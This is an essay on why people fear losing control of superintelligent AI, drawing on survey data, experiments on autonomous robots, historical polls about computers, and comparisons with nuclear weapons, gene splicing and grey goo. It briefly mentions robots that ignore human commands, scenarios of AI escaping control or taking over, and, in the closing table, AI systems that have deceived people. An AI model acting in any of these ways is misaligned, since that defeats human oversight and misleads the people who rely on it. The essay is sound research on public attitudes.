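Participants thought AI was as likely to escape human control as to become more intelligent than humans, but they rated the loss of control about twice as negatively. They also disliked AI making political decisions or watching their private lives, neither of which requires superintelligence. This suggests that people mind being ruled or watched more than being outsmarted. The wording helps to explain the difference in ratings, because an AI more intelligent than humans might cure diseases, while one that "can no longer be controlled" already sounds like a failure.

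The survey's respondents also had to choose one main aim for AI governance. Human control and supervision got 45%, compared with 13% for transparency and 12% for data protection.

The best-known result from this survey seems to point the other way. Across the 71 scenarios, a one-point change in perceived benefit went with about 1.4 times as large a change in the overall rating as a one-point change in perceived risk. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, reports this as evidence that usefulness shapes people's views of AI more than fear does. That is a fair description of the average scenario. For the loss of control, however, the risk rating was so much further from neutral that it mattered more:

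- Risk: 57 × 0.49 = about 28 points off the overall rating.
- Lack of benefit: 24 × 0.67 = about 16 points off.

Together they come to 44 points, close to the actual rating of −46. So the general finding is compatible with a strong fear of losing control. It also can't show which judgement came first. People who instantly dislike an idea may call it both risky and useless, and scenarios that scored high on risk did tend to score low on benefit.

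Participants answered quickly, which is another reason for caution. On average they rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less risky and slightly less bad than losing control of AI, and few people would defend that order if they thought about it. They may have rated destruction lower because they did not believe it would happen.

### Robots that can ignore orders

Experiments are better than surveys at showing what causes a fear, because researchers control what each participant is told. In *Can We Control It?* (2017), Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck showed people a video of robots. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the others that the robots were not autonomous. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They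 also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to research on them.

This is good evidence that a lack of human control makes machines seem more threatening. But a robot that acts without instructions also seems cleverer, and some viewers may have reacted to that. Watching a video of a few robots is also very different from facing a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

*Stay Back, Clever Thing!* (2019), by Jan-Philipp Stein, Benny Liebold and Peter Ohler, links people's dislike of autonomous technology to concerns about control over a situation and about human uniqueness. Only the first concern involves being overpowered. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a 1997 match, humans lost some prestige, but the machine could not make Kasparov do anything. A superintelligence that always obeyed would still outdo people at everything,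 so it should trouble those who care about human uniqueness, but those who only wanted to stay in control might welcome it.

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about their fear of giving certain jobs to AI. Participants rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needed each of eight traits, such as warmth and fairness. They then rated how much of each trait AI could ever have and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI in each job.

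Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI most in jobs where it seemed to lack the qualities required. Among individuals, the effect was tiny. Each required quality that AI seemed to have went with about one point less fear, and the match between AI and the job explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. At the country level, the match explained about 40% of the variation.

AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and the theory that missing traits cause the fear consistently predicted less fear of them than people reported. Something else must also make an AI judge frightening. Power is an obvious candidate, since a defendant cannot refuse a prison sentence. Readers can put down an article by an AI journalist, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17 countries. But doctors and managers have power over people too, and the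 survey did not measure power. Researchers could test whether power matters by telling some participants that the AI judge's rulings are final and others that a defendant can always ask for a human judge instead.

### Have people simply seen too many films?

A simpler explanation is that people fear being overpowered by machines because they have heard so many stories about it. If so, fear should be greater where the stories are darker, and people should fear the kind of revolt they have seen on screen more than they fear mundane dangers.

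Brauner and colleagues describe a study of British attitudes in which Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal tested four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. Only two of the eight, including the idea that AI would make life easier, left people more hopeful than concerned. Another study, of 57 newspaper articles about the program AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, found that Chinese papers portrayed the program as unthreatening more often than American papers did.

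Public opinion shows a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which 47% of North Americans but only 11% of East Asians worried about harmful AI. In their own survey, average fear was among the highest in the United States and among the lowest in Japan, where robots have been heroes of popular comics since the 1950s. But fear was also low in Turkey, which isn't known for friendly robots, and high in India and Saudi Arabia. This comparison can't isolate the effect of stories because countries also differ in many other ways, including their governments and their experience of automation.

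Retelling can also make a frightening subject more frightening. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills gave people balanced information and had each person pass it on to the next. The messages became more negative with each retelling, especially when the subject was one people already dreaded. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. Rumours about superintelligence may well spread in the same way. But because dread strengthened the effect, the experiment supports the dread explanation as much as the stories explanation.

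Stories can explain at most part of the fear. They probably affect what people imagine when they hear the word "superintelligence" more than whether they take it seriously. Audiences have seen many films about vampires and alien invasions, but pollsters do not find majorities worried about either. People seem to need some reason to think that a story could come true, and talking to a chatbot can give them one for AI. Several of the public's main worries about AI, such as scams and job losses, are also poor subjects for films.

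### Are powerful people afraid of their own methods?

*Intelligence: A History*, a 2017 essay by Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, suggests that the fear reveals more about the people who have it than about machines. Cave argued that Western thinkers since Plato have often treated intelligence as giving people a right to rule. Europeans used supposed differences in intelligence to justify slavery and colonial conquest, and men used them to keep women out of public life. Anyone who believes that the clever may rule the less clever will naturally expect a cleverer machine to rule everyone. Cave thought this worry came most easily to privileged white men, who were used to being at the top.

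Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer, made a similar argument about capitalism for BuzzFeed News. He was responding to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth whatever the consequences and crushing their competitors, and that their founders picture their own companies when they imagine a superintelligence.

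The history of the idea fits this explanation fairly well. Samuel Butler and Čapek each took a relationship they knew and imagined humans on the losing side. Butler was running a sheep farm in a British colony when he predicted that machines would keep people as people keep animals. The robots in Čapek's play are workers who rise against their employers.

This explanation accounts less well for who is afraid today. It predicts more fear among people with power than among people without it, but most of the evidence is against this. Dong and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which Americans with lower incomes and less education reported more fear of autonomous robots and AI. In the German survey, men and women saw about the same amount of risk. Dong and colleagues also found no significant link between fear and a country's wealth, individualism or acceptance of hierarchy, although with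 only 20 countries they could have missed a weak or moderate link.

People who have been ruled by others may have their own reasons to be afraid. A worker whose employer has replaced half the staff can imagine being next without ever having exploited anybody. Researchers could compare fear among managers with fear among people of similar income and education who manage nobody. The managers should be more afraid if Cave's and Chiang's argument is right, and less afraid if the fear comes from having been powerless.

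The fear could be justified even if powerful people invented it by looking at themselves. Companies that crush their competitors are building the most advanced AI, and they decide what to reward it for. Chiang's comparison would be a reason to worry if a superintelligence turned out like its makers.

### Could the fear be reasonable?

The remaining explanation is that people have heard the argument that greater intelligence could bring power, have watched AI improve, and have sensibly concluded that it could overpower them. If so, they should become more worried when they hear a good argument for the danger or see AI misbehave, and less worried when they hear a good reply.

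An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gave some evidence of how an argument can affect people's views on AI risk. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on the case for expecting extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended answered the same questions before and after the event.

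Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an equally severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer: 29 raised it, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same one. The effect depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
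|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if people were weighing the argument, which was new to some of them and familiar to others. The result for experts means little, because only two of them changed their answer. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject.

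However, the results can't show how the general public would react, because the people who came had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. Some may have given a higher number afterwards because they sensed that the speaker wanted one, although their answers were anonymous. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People also had to assume, when answering, that companies would develop AI with little outside interference, so somebody who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the real risk was much lower. Soares, who gave the talk, helped to write the study, but he and Kestin describe most of these limits themselves.

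Before the event, people who had read a great deal about the danger gave estimates no higher than those who had read little, which counts against the idea that arguments had made them afraid in the first place. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five short news items were enough to raise people's ratings of the danger, though they contained much less argument than an hour's discussion. Any alarming message may have some effect, whether or not its reasoning is good. To separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the alarm, researchers could randomly assign people to hear a strong case for the danger, a weak one or a strong reply, and question them again a month later. If people respond to the reasoning, their estimates should rise more after the strong case than after the weak one, and fall after the reply.

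A fear that comes from dread can also be reasonable. Psychologists sometimes treat dread as a bias because it makes people worry more about a rare disaster than about scattered accidents that kill just as many. But a town that loses 1,000 people in a day may lose all its doctors at once, whereas it could train new ones if the deaths were spread over 50 years. After extinction, nobody would be left to recover. People who dread superintelligence because nobody could undo its effects are therefore right that irreversibility matters, but the strength of their dread doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

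## Did people fear earlier computers in the same way?

People had some of the same fears about earlier computers. Americans were already uneasy about "thinking machines" in 1963, when few of them had ever seen a computer. By the early 1980s, surveys had found people worried that computers would control their lives. But these surveys did not cover extinction or machines that nobody could switch off, so they show only that some parts of today's fear are that old.

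### The thinking machine of 1963

In May 1963, interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist at IBM, reported the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and in an academic journal in 1970. Most people knew computers only from newspapers and television programmes such as election broadcasts. They called the machines "amazing" and "fantastic", and expected them to help business, science and the space programme.

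Alongside this enthusiasm, Lee found an underlying unease. It came from the idea that a computer was a kind of independent superbrain that thought as people do and could instantly solve problems ordinary people could not even understand. People felt inferior at the thought that a machine might do something they had believed only humans could do, and this troubled them more than losing jobs to automation.

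Lee also wrote of an "unhealthy sense of awe" for a machine that seemed all-powerful and independent of human will. This awe is closer to the fear of superintelligence than a feeling of inferiority is, because it concerns the machine's power. His article gives no percentages, so it can't show how many Americans felt this way. IBM sold computers, so it had an interest in treating the unease as a misunderstanding, as Lee did, but it had no obvious reason to invent the unease.

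Some of the best-known films about dangerous computers came out years after Lee's interviews, so they can't have caused this unease. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* mentions two of them, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and *Colossus* (1970), in which a defence computer takes over the world. Older robot stories or the newspaper articles about "electronic brains" in the 1940s may have contributed.

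### One person could hold both beliefs

In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), Noble and O'Connor summarise the two views of the computer that Lee described, one as an instrument of human purposes and the other as a fairly autonomous entity. Lee called these views "completely independent", meaning that knowing whether someone holds one doesn't help in guessing whether they hold the other.

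Suppose that 70% of people think computers are useful tools and 40% are uneasy about thinking machines (these numbers are invented). If the two beliefs are independent:

- 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of people hold both.
- 28 ÷ 70 = 40% of those who think computers are useful are uneasy, the same share as in the whole population.

In this example, an advertising campaign that convinced everyone that computers were useful would not make anyone less uneasy. A poll that found great enthusiasm for computers would also not show how many people feared them.

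Lee's study showed that the same person could regard computers as both "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines". The published summary of Perry Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) wrongly describes people in the study as holding one view or the other.

Later American polls also found mixed views. In a Harris poll reported by The Christian Science Monitor in 1980 (*US weighs computers*), 60% thought computers had improved the quality of life and 80% thought they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly, so at least 40% must have held both views. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports a telephone survey of 1,076 Texans in early 1984. Their answers to five questions did not form a single scale from optimism to pessimism. For example, 58% expected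 the new technology to give them more control over what they watched and read, but 52% thought the government would be able to use it to invade people's privacy.

The same mixture of hope and fear exists today. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, about as many Americans thought scientific progress was a good reason to build superhuman AI as thought extinction was a good reason not to.

### Computers that take over people's lives

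In June 1971 the Canadian government had a polling firm question 1,030 people about computers. The table shows some of the results from the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972).

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71% | 24% |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% | 29% |
| Computers will make people think less | 55% | 38% |
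| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | 38% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

Twice as many Canadians thought that computers would take over their personal lives as thought that computers could think like humans. At least half of those who feared a takeover therefore did not believe that computers could think this way. So people could fear computers without thinking them especially clever, as Butler had done with steam engines.

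The firm's statistical analysis supports this. Worries about jobs, family life and computers taking over people's lives tended to go together, in a group the firm labelled "Depersonalization/Loss of Control". Belief in a "supermachine" that could think and decide formed a separate group. But the firm warned that the attitudes did not form a sharp pattern, and its "loss of control" meant people losing control of their own lives, not of a machine.

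A few people did imagine something closer to today's fear. In discussions and interviews with a small number of people in Montreal in late 1970, the researchers noted a fear of "man being taken over by 'robots'", and some participants spoke of the computer as a sort of supreme being.

Most Canadians thought the effects were a long way off. Although 84% expected computers to change their own lives only somewhat or not at all, half expected great changes in the lives of children at the time. American voters who think AI could end humanity but don't put it among their top issues may be making a similar distinction.

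The Canadians worried less than many people do now about who would own the machines. When asked who should provide computer services to homes, 39% chose the government and 40% chose business. The researchers found that people trusted the government's honesty and doubted only its efficiency. Few Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted either the federal government or AI companies to make decisions about AI. Differences between Canada and the United States may explain some of this gap, but distrust of the people in charge seems to be a larger part of the fear now than it was then.

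### A magazine's readers and a university's students

A survey from 1975 found less fear. In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, David Ahl reported how 843 people in the United States and Germany answered a questionnaire from the magazine *Creative Computing*. Although 92% of adults agreed that a person could not escape the influence of computers, Ahl concluded that people did not feel particularly threatened. Most adults (73%) thought a computer was "a tool just like a hammer or lathe", and 87% expected computers to improve education. Young people were more pessimistic, especially about jobs.

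Nearly half of the adults (48%) thought that computer polls and predictions influenced election outcomes, which Ahl considered a real danger. The worry that computers would interfere with democracy ranked high in Chapman University's 2026 survey, but it is at least 50 years old. In 1975 it was about forecasts rather than fake videos.

Creative Computing also compared its results with a 1971 survey by *Time* magazine and a federation of computing societies. The share of adults who thought computers dehumanised society had apparently fallen from 54% to 37% in four years. But about a third of Ahl's respondents had training or experience in computing, which was very unusual in 1975, so the drop may only show that he had questioned people who liked computers. The size of his groups is also uncertain. The results table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, while the article says that 36% were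 young, which would be right if somebody had swapped the two numbers.

More importantly, none of Ahl's 17 statements was about computers thinking for themselves or taking control, so respondents had no way to express those fears. The low level of fear he found is therefore poor evidence that the unease of 1963 had gone away.

Morrison repeated Lee's study in Australia about 20 years later. The Australians expressed much concern that computers would take jobs and dehumanise people, and they were uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives. According to Noble and O'Connor, Morrison found that these worries, along with doubts about computers' reliability, explained more of the variation in people's answers than the "beneficial tool" view did. In Lee's study, the "beneficial tool" view had explained the most.

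This is weaker evidence of growing fear than it may seem. Morrison questioned students at the University of New England in New South Wales, whereas Lee sampled the whole American public. Also, the belief that explains the most variation is not necessarily the most common one. If everyone agreed that computers were useful, that belief would explain none of the variation.

Noble and O'Connor surveyed people at the same university in April 1984 by putting questions on the terminals of the library's new computer catalogue. They received 271 usable sets of answers. Some of their 15 statements about technology came from Lee's study, apparently including one about the "man-in-space" programme. Like Lee, they found that distrust and acceptance of computers were separate attitudes. This is only weak support for Lee, because their statistical method is designed to produce unrelated factors.

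The average answers are more interesting. On their scale, lower scores apparently meant stronger agreement:

- Computers "can be used for evil purposes if they fall into the wrong hands": 3.1
- Computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter": 5.7

These library users were much more willing to believe in the misuse of computers than in computers with minds of their own. Quinnipiac's respondents made a similar choice in 2026. People may have ranked these fears this way before chatbots existed, but a few hundred Australian library users can't show that the ranking was common.

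### Does the fear fade as people get used to computers?

In 1964 the psychologist Ulric Neisser reported on about 60 people who used a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hardly any of them were anxious about the machine or thought of it as human. Neisser concluded that the public's unease was a passing phase. Lee's survey seemed to support this. Among college-educated people without technical training, those who knew something about computers through work or friends were less uneasy than those who did not, and people who used computers directly were hardly uneasy.

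These comparisons can't show that using a computer reduces fear, because people who disliked computers had probably avoided working with them. Lee was also unsure whether ordinary people would feel the same about more sophisticated programs that could adapt and hold a conversation, as modern chatbots can.

The evidence on whether familiarity with chatbots reduces fear is mixed. In the Rutgers survey, people who used AI every day were about as worried as Americans in general, but in Anthropic's survey, people who used it daily at work were less afraid of job loss than non-users. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before they first used a chatbot and again several months later.

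### Thirty years of newspaper articles

No pollster has asked the public the same question about losing control of machines since 1963. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to fill part of the gap with newspaper articles. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and mid-2016, and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

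Three paid readers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked any hopes and concerns from a list. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator* films. A paragraph counted if at least one reader marked it.

Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, the military use of AI. When they counted every paragraph that at least one reader had marked, 81% of those paragraphs did express the concern. Requiring two marks removed all the mistakes but also lost 41% of the correct paragraphs. They chose the looser rule partly because some concerns were rare. Loss of control came up only 231 times in 30 years. If the readers made mistakes at the same rate on this topic, about 44 of those 231 mentions were marked by mistake.

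The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Total AI coverage also rose steeply after 2009, so by 2016 a regular reader would have come across the idea of losing control far more often than in the 1980s.

Readers had not necessarily become more afraid. Journalists write about what is new, and often about what famous people say. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article on why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, and a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit their research. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that debate. Coverage of an event that a few dozen experts attended could therefore appear as a change in "public perception".

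The search terms were also too narrow to find some older fears. Fast and Horvitz looked at summaries of articles from before 1986, and the first to mention AI was from 1977, 14 years after Lee's interviews. Americans in 1963 were uneasy about "computers" and "electronic brains", which a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss.

As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise mentions of losing control and used it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The share of AI posts that mentioned losing control followed much the same trend as in the *Times*. The trend is therefore less likely to have been limited to the newspaper, but Reddit's users were not a cross-section of the public, and many of them were probably discussing the same news stories.

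### Were the old fears mistaken, and does it matter?

People had many of today's fears when computers could do very little. They felt inferior to thinking machines, expected computers to take over their lives and jobs, and worried about who might misuse them. Because public fear can arise without danger, it is poor evidence of danger.

The effect of this on a reasonable person's estimate is easy to work out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger to humanity, and then learns that the public is afraid of it:

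- If the public would be twice as likely to be afraid when the danger was real, the estimate should rise to about 18% (0.2 ÷ 1.1).
- If the public would be equally likely to be afraid either way, it should stay at 10%.

The surveys from the 1960s and 1970s are a reason to choose something closer to the second answer, but not to go below 10%. A fear that people would have whether or not the danger was real isn't evidence of either safety or danger.

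The old fears also differed in whether they were about existing computers or future ones. Many of Lee's respondents wrongly believed that the computers of their own time could think. Wiener was warning about what later machines might do, and so, apparently, were the computer scientists in Donald Michie's poll who took the risk of a machine takeover seriously. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* dates the poll to 1972 and notes that almost all the participants thought computers with human-level intelligence were more than 20 years away. These scientists already knew that the computers of 1972 were weak, so that weakness couldn't prove them wrong about the risk.

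Lee's reassurance has become less convincing. He thought the public was uneasy because it didn't understand how much of the work people did by designing the program and preparing the data. That was a good answer in 1966, when a programmer wrote every step the machine would take, but nobody writes out the steps a modern AI agent takes, as the Navier–Stokes project showed. Lee also listed as a popular misconception the belief that a computer could quickly solve complicated problems that ordinary people could not begin to understand, but that belief is now true for some problems in mathematics.

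## How does the fear compare with those of the atom bomb, gene splicing and nanotechnology?

The atom bomb, gene splicing and nanotechnology are better comparisons than early computers for the fear of a machine too powerful to stop. Experts warned that each of the three could cause a catastrophe, whereas early computers could do very little. The bomb led to an arms race that has not ended. Gene splicing turned out to be much safer than its inventors had feared, and nobody has built the nanomachines that caused the alarm. In all three cases, people mostly feared accidents or what other people would do with the technology, and did not expect it to outwit them.

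### The atom bomb

The first warnings came from inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, told the government that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race likely. The government kept their report secret and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

After the war, many of the scientists campaigned for an international authority to control atomic energy. According to *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998), they deliberately set out to frighten the public into demanding one. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little". In 1947 *Reader's Digest* published an imaginary account of a radioactive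 mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing within six weeks, some of them crushed as they fled.

The public was impressed by the atom bomb but not very worried. Eberhart (1947) reported on a national survey from the summer of 1946, in which 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not worried about it at all, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. In *The Gallup Brain*, Lyons describes a poll taken two months after the war in which 53% thought Americans could develop a way to protect themselves from atomic bombs.

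But most of the people who weren't worried did not think the bomb was harmless. Only one in seven of them said they were calm because, for example, America alone had the bomb or would find a defence against it. More often they said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy or that the problem was the government's. One compared it to living in a country with earthquakes, where lying awake every night would do no good.

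These interviews fit two of the explanations for why fear of AI decides so few votes, which are that people feel helpless and that other concerns take up their attention. Eberhart thought people would give the same reasons for ignoring almost any issue that did not affect them immediately, so the bomb's unusual power may have had little to do with why they ignored it.

The scientists' campaign may even have made Americans more supportive of the bomb. In August 1945, Gallup found that 69% thought developing the bomb was a good thing. That share fell to 55% in 1947, but Time reported that 70% wanted the country to keep making bombs, up from 61% in May 1946. By late 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, approval had recovered to 59%, according to Moore, in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. When President Truman backed the much more powerful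 hydrogen bomb in January 1950, most of the public supported him.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the scientists' magazine, concluded in 1951 that the scientists had taught people how terrible the bomb was but hadn't convinced them that negotiation was the solution. Boyer largely agrees. The scientists don't deserve all the blame, because the Soviet Union would have alarmed Americans whatever they had said. But the episode suggests that fear of superintelligence may not lead to a ban. If Americans feared a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one, they might want their own country to build it first.

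Public fear had more effect when it had a narrower target, the testing of bombs. From 1954, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive strontium-90 around the world and into pastures, mothers' milk and babies' teeth. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted a temporary halt to testing to continue. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground, and Boyer thinks public fear played a crucial part. The fallout was already reaching people's homes, scientists could measure it, and there was an obvious remedy.

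Public fear of the atom bomb faded much faster than the danger. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in spring 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it. Boyer explains that the treaties gave an impression of progress and that underground tests gave television nothing to show. Strategists also argued that the weapons kept the peace by making any attack suicidal.

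A lack of protest did not mean that people approved of the atomic bomb. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports that 49% of Californians said the bomb had made life better in 1972, but only 26% said so in 1974. Many had moved to a neutral answer. The second sample had only about 300 people, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Nuclear fear returned in the early 1980s. In April 1982, 48% of Americans thought the country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. That fell to 37% by 1998. A YouGov poll (2025) found 46%, almost the same as in 1982, although the methods differed. The danger never went away, even though the world's stock of warheads has fallen from its peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the stock at 12,187,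 with more than 2,000 on high alert. SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

### Gene splicing

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique often called gene splicing. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

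By 1973 researchers in California had found a simpler method that many laboratories could use. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and copying genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

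The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few were ruled out altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

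That summer, ordinary citizens helped decide whether Harvard University could build a laboratory for moderately risky gene-splicing work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council called a three-month halt, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board listened to experts on both sides for months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council made that recommendation law in February 1977.

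A city of about 100,000 people halted work by some of the world's leading scientists and then set conditions on it. The city could do this because the work needed a particular kind of room in a particular place. Voters today have similar power over AI through data centres, but a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another.

There is less evidence about the wider public. La Porte and Metlay asked Californians to rate possible future technologies on a scale from −3 to +3. The average for altering people's inherited genes to improve later generations fell from −0.70 in 1972 to −1.08 in spring 1974. Of the 12 technologies, only computer banks of data about the public scored lower. The second survey came before Berg's letter, so the letter can't have caused the fall. The question was also about altering people, while the scientists were worried about germs escaping from a laboratory.

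The feared epidemic never came. The weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, scientists learned more about the risks, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Most of the experiments were probably safe, but nobody knew that in 1974. The moratorium delayed them by a few months and gave scientists time to find out.

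The scientists at Asilomar dealt with the danger of accidents in their own laboratories, which they could do something about, but the organisers left deliberate misuse in biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a huge programme to develop such weapons, partly with the new genetics. Engineered organisms still worry experts. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) lists "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, among this year's threats to humanity.

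### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would one day build "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom. One assembler could make almost nothing, so Drexler imagined assemblers that first copied themselves. If some of these escaped and could live off plants and other natural materials, they might consume everything alive, a scenario called "grey goo".

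The danger comes from repeated doubling. In Drexler's example, a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself:

- 10 hours = 36,000 seconds, which is enough time for 36 doublings.
- 2³⁶ = about 69 billion machines.

Drexler calculated that at that rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if their materials lasted. They would run out of materials or energy long before that, but perhaps not before doing terrible damage.

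Drexler was enthusiastic about nanotechnology and wanted people to prepare for it, not abandon it. But in April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that humanity should give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy feared that the products of this research could copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do enormous harm. He also feared that intelligent robots would replace people, so the alarm about nanotechnology was partly about AI.

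Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of predatory nanomachines, brought the idea to a larger audience. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

In a 2004 survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29% of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology. Among the smaller group who could say what it was, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse.

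The academies reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that self-copying nanomachines were possible, and no serious effort to build them. They were more concerned that tiny particles already used in some products might be poisonous, and advised against releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more. The chemist Richard Smalley, another Nobel laureate, had already argued that assemblers could not work as Drexler described. The "fingers" a machine needed to place single atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick, and the atoms they were placing would stick to them.

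Drexler, who had made grey goo famous, never accepted Smalley's argument but did change his mind about the danger. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanotechnology factory would not need machines that could live in the wild, and that nobody would build such a machine by accident. They thought somebody could still build one deliberately, with great difficulty, but they worried more that people would use nanotechnology to mass-produce weapons.

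Fear of superintelligence could fade in a similar way if researchers found that the systems people build have little in common with the ones Bostrom and Omohundro imagined. However, AI has kept improving, whereas the fear of grey goo faded partly because engineers made hardly any progress towards an assembler.

### Is the fear of being outmatched new?

The table compares the three dangers with superintelligence as they looked when the alarm was at its height.

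| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Grey goo | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the power? | The governments that own the weapons | Nobody, if a germ escaped | Nobody after an accident; its makers, if they used it as a weapon | The machine, its owners or nobody |
| Would it have aims of its own? | No | No, though germs multiply and evolve | No, though it would multiply | Possibly |
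| Had anyone demonstrated the danger? | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The technique, but not the harm | No | No, though weaker systems have deceived people |
| Could people reverse it? | They could dismantle the weapons, but not undo a war | They could stop the experiments, but perhaps not recall a germ | Probably not, once it had spread | Perhaps not |
| Did those who warned also build it? | Many did | Yes | No, though Drexler promoted the idea | Some do |

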